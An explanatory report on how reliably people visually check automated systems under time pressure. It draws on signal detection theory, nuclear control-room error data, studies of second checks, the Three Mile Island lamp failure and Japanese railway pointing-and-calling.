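# How Reliable Are Human Visual Checks of Automated Systems Under Time Pressure?

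## What a visual check is and how its reliability is measured

A visual check means looking at a system, a display or an image to decide whether it is as it should be. Control-room operators make visual checks when they glance along a row of gauges, train drivers when they look for a signal, and airport screeners when they study an X-ray of a bag. Much of the equipment they use runs automatically, and the person is there to catch the cases it gets wrong. Often nobody backs that person up, so safety depends on how often the check succeeds.

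Two fields provide methods for studying how reliable visual checks are. Human reliability analysis, a branch of engineering, estimates how often people fail at a given task, so that a safety study can account for operator errors as well as failures of equipment such as pumps and valves. Experimental psychology provides ways to find out why a person failed, particularly whether they could not see the fault or saw something but did not report it.

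### The steps of a check

A household boiler, for example, regulates its own temperature, but the water pressure in the pipes falls slowly over months, so the owner has to look at a gauge now and then. The gauge has a needle and a green band from 1 to 2 bar. The band is a reference mark, meaning a fixed line, zone, grid or target against which a person judges a state or position by eye. The owner only has to see whether the needle is in the band, without reading the exact pressure. This is called check-reading.

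Checking the pressure dial takes the owner a couple of seconds, but six things have to go right. First, she must notice that a check is due, and since nothing prompts her, she may go all winter without looking. Second, she must look at the right dial, though the temperature dial next to it may also have a needle and a green band. Third, she must see the needle's position through dust and from an awkward angle. Fourth, she must compare it with what she ought to expect. Even an accurate reading can mislead her at this step, because water expands as it heats, so a needle just inside the green band while the radiators are hot will drop out of it overnight as the water cools. Fifth, she must decide whether a needle on the edge of the band needs attention. Sixth, she must act, and a phone call may interrupt her before she reaches the valve.

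The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) 2022 *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, part of a method for estimating human error in nuclear plants, divides the process more formally. It splits detection alone into five parts: forming an idea of what to look for, choosing and attending to a source, perceiving and classifying what is there, verifying the result, and recording or reporting it. Making sense of the reading, choosing a response and carrying it out are separate functions, and analysts estimate the chance of failure at each one assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Small risks add up across steps, so if each of the owner's six steps succeeded 99% of the time, about 6% of her checks would still fail. Knowing which step failed also matters for fixing it, because a calendar reminder helps if she forgets to check but not if the problem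 is dust on the glass.

When a person has to find the thing to check in a cluttered scene, looking has two parts. *Time pressure and reward value's influence on visual search performance and behavior* (El Iskandarani and Riggs, 2026) distinguishes target acquisition, which lasts until the eyes first land on the target, from target verification, in which the person works out whether the object is the one they want. A searcher can miss an object by never looking at it, or by looking straight at it and mistaking it for something else.

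### Human error probability

The basic measure of reliability is the human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Three failed checks in 1,000 give a probability of 0.003. According to the course notes for Hanover College's *PSY 330 Human Factors* (2000), this figure does not show whether the next check will fail, what type of error to expect, or why.

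"Error" has a narrow sense here. *A guide to practical human reliability assessment* quotes Alan Swain's 1989 definition of an error as an action that exceeds "some limit of acceptability". The definition also covers a failure to act. The limit depends on the system, so misreading a boiler's pressure gauge by a tenth of a bar is an error only if the boiler can't tolerate a difference of that size.

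Opportunities for error are harder to count than errors. Organisations record accidents with some care but keep few records of uneventful checks, and an "opportunity" might mean a shift, a round of inspection or a single gauge check. If each round covers twenty gauges, one error in every 100 rounds is one error in every 2,000 gauge checks, so a reader who confuses the two units will misjudge the error rate by a factor of twenty.

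Human error probability per item is especially misleading when faults are rare. If one item in 1,000 is faulty and an inspector passes every item without looking, his error probability is only 0.001, but he misses every fault. Detecting this failure requires counting errors on faulty and sound items separately.

### Sensitivity and response criterion

Signal detection theory is a way of counting an observer's correct and incorrect responses. *Beyond detection rate* includes a short primer on its simplest form, in which every case gives the observer some amount of evidence for a fault. Faulty cases give more evidence on average than sound ones, but the amount varies within each group, and the two ranges overlap. The observer sets a threshold and reports a fault whenever the evidence exceeds it. A reported fault is a hit if the fault is real and a false alarm if it isn't. An unreported fault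 is a miss, and not reporting a fault in a sound case is a correct rejection.

Two numbers describe the observer. Sensitivity is how well a person tells faulty cases from sound ones, apart from any leaning towards one answer, and its usual measure is d′ ("d prime"). The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before reporting a fault, and its usual measure is c. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue* gives the standard formulas:

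d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the center of the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 10% becomes about −1.28. A d′ of zero means the checker is guessing. A positive c means the checker is reluctant to report a fault, which leads to fewer false alarms but also fewer hits.

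Two hypothetical inspectors, Anna and Ben, perform identically when they can take as long as they want. Their employer then speeds up the line.

| Inspector | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, unhurried | 80% | 10% | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Anna, hurried | 60% | 10% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Ben, hurried | 60% | 2.5% | 2.2 | 0.9 |

Under time pressure, Anna and Ben both miss 40 faults in every 100, but for different reasons. Anna has lost sensitivity, so faulty and sound items look more alike to her than they did. Ben tells them apart as well as ever but wants more evidence before he reports a fault. A manager who counts only missed faults would not see this difference. More time per item, or a better image, would help Anna. Ben might only need to hear that his employer minds a missed fault much more than a false alarm.

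Anna's c has also risen, but her standard of evidence relative to the sound items has not changed, which is why her false-alarm rate is the same as before. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the average sound case and the average faulty case, and that midpoint moves when the two averages draw closer together. The resulting rise in c can look like caution.

Ben's strictness may also be reasonable. If one item in 1,000 is faulty, an unhurried inspector with the figures in the table raises about 100 false alarms per 1,000 items and has a four-in-five chance of finding the one real fault. More than 99% of the inspector's reports are therefore wrong. Inspectors in these conditions have a reason to require stronger evidence before reporting a fault, but doing so makes them miss more of the real ones.

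### Unfinished checks and hasty checks

Time pressure means having less time for a check than one would take if free to choose. (Experimenters create it by telling people to hurry or by setting a deadline.) It can defeat a check in two ways: the person does not finish, or finishes badly. NRC keeps these apart and combines them as

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

where Pt is the chance that the time needed exceeds the time available, for someone working at a normal pace, and Pc is the chance of an error when the time is sufficient. The extra errors that people make because they feel hurried belong in Pc.

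Whether a check is finished depends on how long it takes and how much time is available. Times for human tasks usually cluster around a middle value with a long tail of slow performances, and NRC recommends a lognormal distribution for them, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a check has a median time of 40 seconds and that the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of 0.5. With 60 seconds available, the limit is ln(60/40) ÷ 0.5 = 0.81 standard deviations above the median, and about 21% of checks overrun it. With 30 seconds available, about 72% do.

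The limit would have to be about 91 seconds, more than twice the median, to reduce overruns to 5%. A planner who knew only the median would have thought 60 seconds generous. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) raises this concern about nuclear plants, where analysts commonly use a single figure for the time a task needs, which can hide the risk from variation among crews.

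The time available varies as well. In an illustration by NRC, an action takes 20 minutes at the median and 24 at the 95th percentile, while the time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The probability of overrunning is 0.0029. If the time available is fixed at its median of 30 minutes, the probability falls to 0.00013, about twenty times smaller. Nearly all the risk comes from cases where the crew is slow and the time available is short. Analysts also know least about these cases. When NRC modeled the time available with a Weibull distribution, a plausible alternative to the original lognormal, the probability rose to 0.025.

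Hasty checks are subject to the speed-accuracy trade-off, the tendency of faster decisions to be less accurate. Heitz (2014), in *The speed-accuracy tradeoff*, describes it as close to universal in choice behaviour, from insects to primates. *Quantifying the benefits of using decision models* explains that when incoming information is uncertain, a more accurate answer requires more information, which takes longer to gather. In many models of decision-making, a person collects evidence until the balance in favour of one answer reaches a threshold, and hurry lowers that threshold. The threshold differs from the response criterion, since a lower threshold makes both answers quicker and less certain, whereas a stricter criterion favours "no fault" over "fault".

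If one glance at a display gives a d′ of 1, and each further glance adds evidence of the same quality with independent noise, four glances give a d′ of 2. This is because the evidence grows in proportion to the number of glances, while the noise grows only with its square root. An unbiased observer would find 69% of faults after one glance and 84% after four, and the false alarm rate would fall from 31% to 16%. Real glances are rarely so independent, since a reflection on the glass, for example, affects all four. Extra time then improves accuracy less than calculated here, and a hurried person loses less by skipping it.

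NRC's formula treats Pc and Pt as separate, but a person at work can lower one by letting the other rise. In the earlier example, the median check takes 40 seconds and the limit is 30. Halving the time spent on each check cuts overruns from 72% to 21%. Even if errors in the finished checks rose from 5% to 20%, total failures would fall from about 73% to 37%. Rushing is sensible in that case, and telling the person to be careful would make matters worse. These totals count every unfinished check as a failure. An unfinished check has the same effect as a miss if the machine carries on when time runs out, but if the machine stops and waits, the result is a delay.

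### Haste, sleep loss and time on task

Tired people and rushed people make some of the same mistakes, but for different reasons. Time pressure comes from the situation and lasts only as long as the deadline is in force. Sleep loss is a condition that a person brings to work. Time on task is how long the person has been doing the same checking work without a break, and it can wear down even someone who slept well. A screener at the end of an unbroken hour, a pilot woken at three in the morning and a clerk with a queue at the desk may all miss the same kind of detail, but the screener needs a change of work, the pilot needs sleep, and the clerk needs a shorter queue.

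NRC likewise lists mental fatigue separately from time pressure and stress. It describes fatigue as including failing vigilance, reduced working memory and the use of shortcuts. In slides on the method, NRC staff name long hours, sustained demanding work and lack of sleep as distinct sources of fatigue. NRC defines time pressure more narrowly than the definition above, as the person's own sense of urgency. That sense may not match the time available, so an operator with time to spare can still be under time pressure.

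The method gives each adverse condition a weight, which is the error rate under that condition divided by the rate without it. It adds the amount by which each weight exceeds 1, then adds 1 to the sum and multiplies the result by the base probability. With an invented base probability of 0.001, a weight of 3 for time pressure and a weight of 2 for fatigue, the error probability is 0.001 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.004. Multiplying the weights instead would give 0.006. Adding them assumes that fatigue raises the error probability by the same amount whether or not the person is hurried, which has to be checked against evidence.

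Fatigue also slows people down, so more checks run past the deadline. If it raised the median time for the 40-second check to 50 seconds, the share exceeding a 60-second limit would rise from 21% to about 36%, even if the finished checks were just as accurate.

### What the person is checking

The boiler owner looks at the boiler's physical state, or at an instrument that shows it, so her evidence comes from the boiler itself. She compares what she sees with a reference mark that shows what is normal, and the check is then complete.

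An automated aid is a system that gives a person a diagnosis, warning or recommendation, which the person may accept or reject. When the person checks the aid, the fault to find is a wrong recommendation, so a hit means rejecting bad advice and a false alarm means rejecting good advice. To do better than guess, the person needs evidence that does not come from the aid, such as the raw readings behind a diagnosis, and the time spent collecting it is part of the check. A thorough check may therefore take nearly as long as doing the work without the aid, and an organisation that installed the aid to save time will probably not have allowed for that.

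When a person is standing by to take over from a machine, the main difficulty is noticing that a check is due. The need arises unannounced, perhaps after hours in which nothing went wrong. NRC counts the time available from when the operators acknowledge a cue to when the system would cross its safety limit, so every second of inattention leaves less time for everything else. The person must then work out what the machine was doing before taking any useful action. Someone who could judge the situation correctly in five seconds when already watching may need much longer if they have not been watching, and a late warning leaves them less time to do it.

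## Nuclear control rooms: reading indicators and checking a colleague

A nuclear power plant's control room has hundreds of meters, lamps and alarms or, in newer plants, computer screens that show the same information. Automatic systems handle most of the moment-to-moment control. A small crew watches the instruments, works through written procedures, and steps in when equipment fails. Crews train regularly in full-scope simulators, which are working replicas of a control room. Training sessions leave a record of both successful and failed checks, so researchers can calculate how often checks fail.

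### Limit marks and aligned pointers

The study of check-reading began with aircraft. A four-engined bomber of the 1940s had several dials for each engine, and someone in the cockpit had to notice one bad reading among a dozen or more good ones. In the late 1940s Melvin Warrick and Walter Grether, psychologists working for the US Air Force, studied panels on which all the pointers faced the same way when the engines ran normally. People found a deviant dial faster and with fewer mistakes on these panels than on panels where the normal position varied from dial to dial.

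When all the pointers in a row of dials normally point the same way, one that deviates stands out. If each dial has its own normal position, the viewer has to check the dials one at a time and remember what each should show. By the 1960s experimenters had tried painting lines on the panel between the dials, so that a row of normal pointers completed a continuous stripe, and errors fell further.

Limit marks, like the green band on the boiler gauge, help in a similar way on a single meter. The operator compares the needle with a visible mark instead of a remembered number. Marks can also help people judge motion, as when astronauts dock a spacecraft by hand, but a control-room needle usually moves slowly and the operator only has to see which side of the mark it is on. A mark can still mislead, because a range that suits a reactor at full power may be wrong for one that is shutting down.

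The experimenters measured real errors, but in artificial conditions, because participants knew that a deviant dial would soon appear. A designer can use the results to choose between two panels, but not to estimate the error rate of an operator who has seen normal readings all week and expects another one.

### The handbook's estimates

Engineers who assess the safety of a plant need that error rate. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, set out to supply it, along with rates for turning valves, following procedures and many other tasks. Their draft led to a final version in 1983. For an operator who check-reads one particular display, the 1983 estimates are:

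| Display | Human error probability |
|---|---|
| Digital indicator | 0.001 |
| Meter with easily seen limit marks | 0.001 |
| Meter with limit marks that are hard to see | 0.002 |
| Meter without limit marks | 0.003 |
| Chart recorder with limit marks | 0.002 |
| Chart recorder without limit marks | 0.006 |

These figures are expert judgements informed by data. Swain and Guttmann derived their probabilities from "related performance measures and experience", drawing on plants, simulators, military and industrial records, laboratory experiments with artificial tasks, and expert opinion. The published record of the final version, Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, still describes the probabilities as "estimated". The ranking of marked meters above unmarked ones agrees with the older experiments. The probabilities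 themselves depend much more on Swain and Guttmann's judgement, and in the draft they recommend the figures only for comparing designs and for rough comparisons between plants.

The handbook also gives each estimate in the table an uncertainty factor of three, so the rate could be from about 0.0003 to 0.003 for a well-marked meter and from 0.001 to 0.009 for an unmarked one. These ranges overlap, and the estimated benefit of limit marks is no larger than the uncertainty in either rate.

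The table applies to an operator who has a reason to look at a particular display. Swain and Guttmann give separate, much higher miss rates for an operator who scans the whole board once an hour for anything that has drifted. They also estimate how likely a person on a daily walk around the plant is to notice something wrong, such as a valve in the wrong position. In their model, that likelihood declines with each day the person misses the problem.

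The handbook's figures have stayed in use longer than the equipment they describe. Boring (2014), in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, traces most later methods to the handbook's data and notes that its check-reading table has seven entries for analog equipment and only one for digital indicators. None of the methods then common in the US nuclear industry was intended for computerised control rooms.

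### What Korean crews got wrong

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) has collected counts that can be compared with these estimates. In its HuREX project (Human Reliability data EXtraction), experts review recordings and logs from licensed crews' training sessions, divide the work into small tasks, and mark each task as a success or a failure. A failure is an error of omission if someone skipped the task, or an error of commission if someone did it wrongly.

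*Estimating Recovery Failure Probabilities in Off-normal Situations from Full-Scope Simulator Data* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2016) reports on 223 sessions in analog control rooms. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024), a study for the NRC, gives counts from 165 sessions between 2017 and 2019 in the digital control room of a newer Korean reactor, the APR-1400. The table below groups the digital counts under the 2016 paper's headings.

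| Task | Errors, analog rooms | Errors, digital rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a discrete state, such as a lamp or an alarm | 3 of 2,864 (0.10%) | 22 of 11,557 (0.19%) |
| Measuring a parameter, such as a pressure or its trend | 14 of 1,298 (1.1%) | 5 of 11,235 (0.04%) |
| Diagnosing what has gone wrong | 8 of 30 (27%) | 0 of 12 |

The second row includes check-reading in the strict sense. Crews did this 371 times in the analog rooms and 1,594 times in the digital ones without a recorded error, but the true error rate may still be above zero. From the digital count, Park and colleagues calculate a mean estimate of 0.0003 and an upper limit of about 0.0012, which is consistent with the handbook's 0.001.

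The analog and digital rooms differ most in how often crews made errors when measuring parameters. In the analog rooms, crews made errors about ten times as often when measuring a parameter as when checking a lamp or another discrete state. In the digital rooms, they made fewer errors with parameters than with discrete states. A likely reason is that a screen can show a number, while an operator reading a meter has to judge a needle against a scale, although the crews, plants and simulated emergencies also differed. The apparent rise in discrete-state errors from analog to digital rooms is much less certain, because the analog figure comes from only three errors. Of the 22 discrete-state errors in the digital rooms, 19 came from 9,572 checks of an indicator, such as whether a valve was open or closed.

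Diagnosis looks weak in the analog data and error-free in the digital data, but the digital data include only twelve diagnoses, too few to tell whether the difference is real. Crews who misdiagnosed one event in ten would still make no errors in twelve diagnoses more than a quarter of the time. Park and colleagues put the error rate for diagnosis in digital rooms between 0.02% and 14.5%. The two datasets may also classify tasks differently. The digital data include 197 cases of "identifying overall status", with one error, and the 2016 data have no cases in that category.

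Many failed checks in the analog rooms began with the shift supervisor, who works through the procedure and tells the other operators what to look at. Supervisors made 17 errors in 2,898 instructions to gather information, and the operators who did the looking also made 17 errors in total. Thirteen of the supervisors' errors were omitted instructions, which a clearer meter would not have prevented.

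Crews made errors more often when taking actions than when reading information. In the digital rooms they made 27 errors in 22,792 information tasks, or 0.12%, and 77 errors in 3,771 actions such as closing a valve or adjusting a flow, or 2.0%. Some of this gap may come from the method, because turning the wrong control leaves an entry in the log, while a misread gauge may go unrecorded if the operator says nothing. The crews also knew they were in training and that something would go wrong, so they had more reason to look closely than a crew on an ordinary night shift.

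Park and colleagues also report on SHEEP (Simplified Human Error Experimental Program), an Idaho National Laboratory experiment in which 36 licensed Korean operators and 36 nuclear engineering students each ran a simplified simulator alone. On the more complex of the two simulators, the students made errors in 1.3% of indicator checks and the licensed operators in 0.6%, compared with 0.2% for the full crews in the digital control rooms. Training evidently helps even with a task as simple as seeing whether a valve is open. The gap between lone operators and crews is harder to explain, because the lone operators had no colleagues to help them and were also using unfamiliar equipment.

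### When one person checks another

Plants also have a second person check what the first has done or seen. The 1983 handbook estimates that, on a routine task, the checker misses one error in ten when following written material and one in five without it. In a special, one-off check where something has put the checker on the alert, the estimate is one error missed in twenty. It is one in a hundred when the checker takes an active part, for example by making a measurement. Someone who reads out the steps while a partner carries them out misses an estimated one in two of the partner's errors.

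These figures are also judgements, and they are far higher than the 0.001 for reading a well-marked meter. Unlike an operator who reads a meter to learn the answer, a checker thinks he already knows it, because a competent colleague has just done the job and such jobs are nearly always done correctly.

A further difficulty is dependence, the degree to which one person's error makes the same error by the checker more likely. Two operators may share a mistaken belief about which pump is running, or the second may glance at the gauge and see the number that the first has just read out. The handbook represents dependence with five levels, as points on a continuum. Suppose that each of two people, working alone, would miss a certain fault with probability N = 0.01. The handbook's formulas then give the chance that the second misses it after the first has done so:

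| Dependence | Formula | Second person's miss probability | Both miss, per 10,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.01 | 1 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 15 |
| High | (1 + N) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | about 50 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 |

The low-dependence formula assumes that one second check in 20 simply repeats the first check's result and that the other 19 are independent. The share that repeats the first result rises to one in seven at moderate dependence and one in two at high dependence. Without a second check, 100 faults in every 10,000 would get through. A planner who assumes the two people are independent expects the second check to reduce this number a hundredfold. The reduction is about 17-fold with low dependence and only twofold with high dependence.

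Training the checker to be more accurate makes little difference. If it reduced the checker's miss probability from 0.01 to 0.001, the figure for moderate dependence would fall only from 0.151 to 0.144. Moving from moderate to low dependence, perhaps by having the checker read the instrument before hearing the first person's answer, would instead reduce it to 0.06. But the constants in the handbook's formulas were set at round values, and the analyst has to judge which level of dependence fits a given pair of people. That choice alone can change the result by a factor of eight.

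### How often errors were caught

The Korean data include counts of recoveries, in which someone noticed and corrected an error. Crews in the digital rooms recovered 15 of 27 information errors but only 10 of 77 execution errors. Crews in the analog rooms recovered 6 of 17 information errors and 9 of 20 execution errors. Park and colleagues suggest that the large shared display and personal workstations in a digital room help people notice that they have misread something. For execution errors, they point to the extra work of opening windows and moving between screens.

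In these sessions, 44% of information errors and 87% of execution errors went uncorrected. If the dependence table covered recovery, the first figure would be near high dependence and the second between high and complete dependence. This comparison is rough. Nobody in the sessions was assigned to check every action, so a formal second check might do better. The sessions also ended before a new shift could arrive and look at the plant afresh.

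On the more complex simulator in the SHEEP experiment, licensed operators working alone recovered 3 of their 27 errors, and the students, also working alone, recovered none of their 82. The operators recovered 1 of 12 information errors, compared with 15 of 27 for crews in the full simulator. They recovered 1 of 9 execution errors, about the same proportion as the crews. Colleagues therefore seem to have helped a good deal in catching misreadings but hardly at all in catching wrong actions, although the counts for lone operators are very small and the simulators differed.

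Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with an assumption in the Cause-Based Decision Tree, an established method in the nuclear industry. The method multiplies an error probability by 0.1 when the operator has a chance to review the work and by 0.5 when an extra crew member does. A factor of 0.1 implies that people catch nine in ten of their own errors. The licensed operators in SHEEP caught about one in nine on the complex simulator and just under one in four on the simple one. Park and colleagues conclude that the method's multipliers may need adjusting.

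In the 2016 paper, crews recovered 47 of 140 errors of all kinds, and someone other than the person who made the error started 32 of those recoveries. At least 23 of the 47 began with the written procedure, for example when a later step sent an operator back to the same equipment. A procedure that sends operators back to important valves can therefore work as a second check without a second person.

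Crews took an average of 215 seconds to recover errors, but a few very late recoveries raised that average, and the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to the times has a median of about 57 seconds. Crews recovered all three errors in which someone had overlooked a lamp or alarm, since a lamp stays lit and anyone can see it later. They recovered only one of seven misjudged trends. A single operator usually watched those values on a small indicator, and the values kept changing, so the evidence of the mistake soon disappeared.

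Hospitals rely on second checks, like police units in which two people confirm a face match. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Johanna Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 doses, but the second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the result of a dose calculation.

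Where double checks were mandatory, the researchers found no significant association between checking and fewer medication errors. Very few of those checks were independent, so the result provides little evidence about independent checks. Nurses also double-checked 416 doses that did not require it, and errors were less common in those cases. Nurses who ask for a check voluntarily may have a particular doubt, and may also be more careful in general, so the study cannot show that the checks prevented the errors.

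### Automation and the neglected gauge

Automation can take over an action and leave the person to watch the result. Park and colleagues used the simpler SHEEP simulator to test how this affects errors. Participants started up a simulated reactor. In some runs they moved the rods that regulate its power, and in others automation moved the rods. Fifteen students and fifteen licensed operators supplied data for each version of the task.

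Automatic control required fewer steps, but the students made more errors on the automated tasks. While the power was rising, they also had to monitor the core temperature themselves and open bypass valves to keep it below 399°C, because the reactor would shut down above that limit. Many of them started the automatic control, which worked as designed, then turned to other work and stopped watching the temperature.

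The size of the effect is uncertain. Park and colleagues report a "regression coefficient" of 4.119 for students and say that they were 4.119 times more likely to make an error on automated tasks. A logistic regression coefficient is normally the logarithm of an odds ratio, so 4.119 would mean that the odds of an error rose about sixtyfold. That is hard to believe, because the correlation between automation and error among the students was very weak (0.094). The figure is more likely to be the odds ratio itself, which is close to a ratio of probabilities when errors are rare.

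The students' result was significant only at the 90% level, a weaker standard than the usual 95%. The corresponding figure for licensed operators was 1.683, which was not significant at either level. Park and colleagues suggest that expertise may cancel the problem. But the operators' result was in the same direction as the students', and a study could easily miss a small effect in a group of this size. The experiment therefore gives some reason for concern about novices and does not rule out the same problem in experts.

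### Time pressure in the methods

None of these counts separates hurried checks from unhurried ones. Every session in the 2016 paper simulated an abnormal event or an emergency, so the error rates include whatever hurry the crews felt. KAERI's reviewers noted signs of time pressure only when they recorded an error. To calculate how much hurry raises the error rate, they would need the same information about the tasks that went well.

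*SACADA and HuREX part 2* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2021) compares HuREX with SACADA, the NRC's own collection of simulator results. Plant staff enter the SACADA results themselves and record the workload as normal, concurrent demands, or multiple concurrent demands. In one exercise, a steam generator tube bursts and reactor coolant leaks into the steam system. After cooling the reactor to a target temperature, the crew has less than nine minutes to lower the pressure.

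SACADA also describes each task by many other conditions, with 60,000 to 3 million possible combinations depending on the type of task. Few combinations have enough results for a reliable error rate, so analysts pool similar ones. One of their rules is not to pool tasks at the highest workload with those at lower workloads. This keeps successes on easier tasks from masking the failures of overloaded crews, but it leaves fewer results for the conditions in which time is shortest.

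Methods for estimating error therefore rely largely on assumptions about the effect of time. The 1983 handbook's curve puts the chance that a crew has still not diagnosed an unusual event at 0.1 after 10 minutes, 0.01 after 20 and 0.001 after 30. The handbook also multiplies error probabilities to account for stress. SPAR-H, a later method, takes its basic probabilities from the handbook and multiplies them by ten when the time available is barely enough. If the time is inadequate, it treats failure as certain.

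The NRC's current method replaces the single multiplier with the separate calculation of unfinished checks described in the previous section. It still uses a weight for the effect of feeling rushed, and the Korean counts cannot confirm that weight.

### The light at Three Mile Island

The best-known indicator failure in a control room involved a lamp that the operators read correctly. On 28 March 1979, a fault stopped the flow of water to the steam generators at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and coolant kept escaping.

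A lamp on the control panel lit when the control system sent power to open the valve and went out when the system cut the power to let it close. The lamp showed only the command, not the valve's position. The operators saw that the lamp was out and concluded that the valve was shut, but it was still open. Coolant escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a backup valve, and by then the reactor core was badly damaged.

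HuREX reviewers might well have scored the glance at that lamp as a success, because the operators looked at the right indicator and read it correctly. But the lamp looked the same whether the valve had closed or had stuck open, so an observer relying on it alone would have had a sensitivity of zero. Neither more time at the panel nor a second person looking at the same lamp would have helped. Even if the two people worked separately, they would have drawn the same conclusion from the same evidence, so their checks would have been completely dependent.

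The temperature in the pipe beyond the valve was high, a sign that hot coolant could be flowing through, but the valve had been leaking before the accident and the operators attributed the reading to that leak. They also had little time to think about it because more than a hundred alarms sounded in the first few minutes. A gauge showed a high water level in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the reactor's pressure. The operators took this to mean that the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply, but the reactor was losing water through the open valve above the tank.

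In the same accident, two valves that should have let emergency water through to the steam generators were also closed. Lamps on the panel correctly showed this, but a maintenance tag hung over one lamp, and the crew took about eight minutes to discover the problem. A tidier panel could have prevented that delay, but the relief valve needed a sensor on the valve itself.

Digital control rooms can reproduce a version of the relief-valve problem, because a screen can show a faulty sensor's reading as clearly as a sound one's. To catch the fault, an operator needs a second measurement that does not depend on the same sensor, and enough time to compare the two. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) examines how failures in sensors, automatic controls and displays affect operators. NRC had already added the resulting guidance to its design-review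 guidelines in 2020.

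## Japanese railways: pointing at a signal and calling it out

A train driver often has nobody else in the cab to confirm what a signal showed, so Japanese railways teach a way of checking that is hard to do absent-mindedly. The worker looks at an object, points at it, and says aloud what it is and what state it is in. In English the practice is usually called pointing and calling, and its Japanese names include *shisa kanko* and *yubisashi kosho*.

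### At the signal and at the doors

*ＫＹＴの手法*, a guide to hazard-prediction training from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, describes the full gesture in four movements. The worker first looks at the object. With his left hand on his hip, he then stretches out his right arm, points with his index finger and names what he is checking. He raises the hand to his ear and pauses to ask himself whether all is really well. If it is, he swings the hand down towards the object and says "*Yoshi!*" ("good").

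The driver points at a signal and calls out its name and what it shows. IEEE EMBS, a society for biomedical engineers, gives two other examples. When a speed limit begins in 500 metres, the driver points at the sign and says "Limit 65 Distance 500". When leaving a station, the driver points at the timetable and reads out the departure time to the second.

The conductor rides at the back and works the doors. The Japan Times reports from Tokyo that before opening them on a ten-car train, he confirms that the train has stopped in the right place and calls "Ten-car stop position, OK!" Before ringing the door-closing bell, he checks the repeater, a signal that shows him what the driver sees at the front, and calls "Repeater, OK!" Just before departure, he points in the direction of travel and announces that the train can move.

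One story traces the practice to Yasoichi Hori, a steam-train driver in the early 1900s who was supposedly losing his sight. He called out each signal to his fireman, who called it back. A railway manual included this "call and response" by 1913. Nishiue, a former train crew member, writes in *Pointing and Calling* that crews added the pointing in the late 1920s, and that Japanese National Railways first required it in 1970. In Hori's version, the fireman also looked at the signal, a second check that a driver alone in a modern cab doesn't have.

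Factories, construction sites and logistics firms in Japan now use the method too, and railways in New York, France, China and Indonesia have adopted versions of it.

### The button experiment

Most claims for pointing and calling rest on one experiment, which Japan's Railway Technical Research Institute carried out in 1994. The ministry's guide gives the results:

| What participants did before acting | Errors per 100 actions | Share of the errors made with no measure |
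|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.38 | 100% |
| Called only | 1.0 | 42% |
| Pointed only | 0.75 | 32% |
| Pointed and called | 0.38 | 16% |

These figures almost certainly come from a 1996 study by Haga, Akatsuka and Shiroto, *Laboratory experiment for verifying the effectiveness of "finger-pointing and call"*. Haga (2017) describes the task in *How can psychology contribute to safety?*. Coloured circles appeared on a screen in random order, and participants pressed the button of the matching colour as quickly and accurately as they could. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four conditions.

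Pointing and calling together removed 84% of the errors, leaving 0.38 per 100. This is close to the 0.32 expected if each had cut errors by its own proportion independently, so both seem worth keeping. The exact figures are less certain than the ranking of the groups. The group that did both made significantly fewer errors than every other group, but calling alone more than halved the errors without reaching statistical significance. A drop that large usually misses significance only when a study is small or its participants vary widely.

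The laboratory task was simple. The circle was always in plain view, and participants knew that another was coming. The errors were wrong button presses, so someone who saw a red circle clearly could still make one. The Korean control-room crews also made mistakes far more often when acting than when reading, and pointing and calling may likewise have prevented more slips of the hand than misreadings.

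Two related experiments make the result more credible. *The effects of "finger pointing and calling" on cognitive control processes* (Shinohara, Naito and colleagues, 2013) describes a 1965 study by Kiyomiya and colleagues that used five visual stimuli and the same four conditions. That study also found fewer errors with the full method. Haga and his co-workers ran a second experiment in which an improper visual signal could trigger a response. Pointing and calling also reduced these errors, which more closely resemble a driver starting off on the wrong signal.

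How much pointing and calling helps may depend on how often people make errors without it. In *Does finger pointing toward drug names prevent confusion between similar names* (2016), Mitobe and Higuchi asked 16 participants to look quickly through four drug names and decide whether a particular one was there. Pointing reduced errors only when the list contained a single similar name. They suggest that pointing helps when the error rate is fairly high. Drivers surely misread signals much less often than one time in forty, so the button experiment alone is not enough reason to expect an 84% reduction on a railway.

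### Why it might work

In *Effect of finger pointing on eye movement* (2007), Haga lists the usual explanations for why pointing and calling helps. Pointing directs attention to the object. Using the eyes, ears, mouth and muscles together makes the confirmation more reliable. Speech and movement keep the worker alert, and the extra step prevents a flustered response. Other researchers add that saying something aloud makes it easier to remember.

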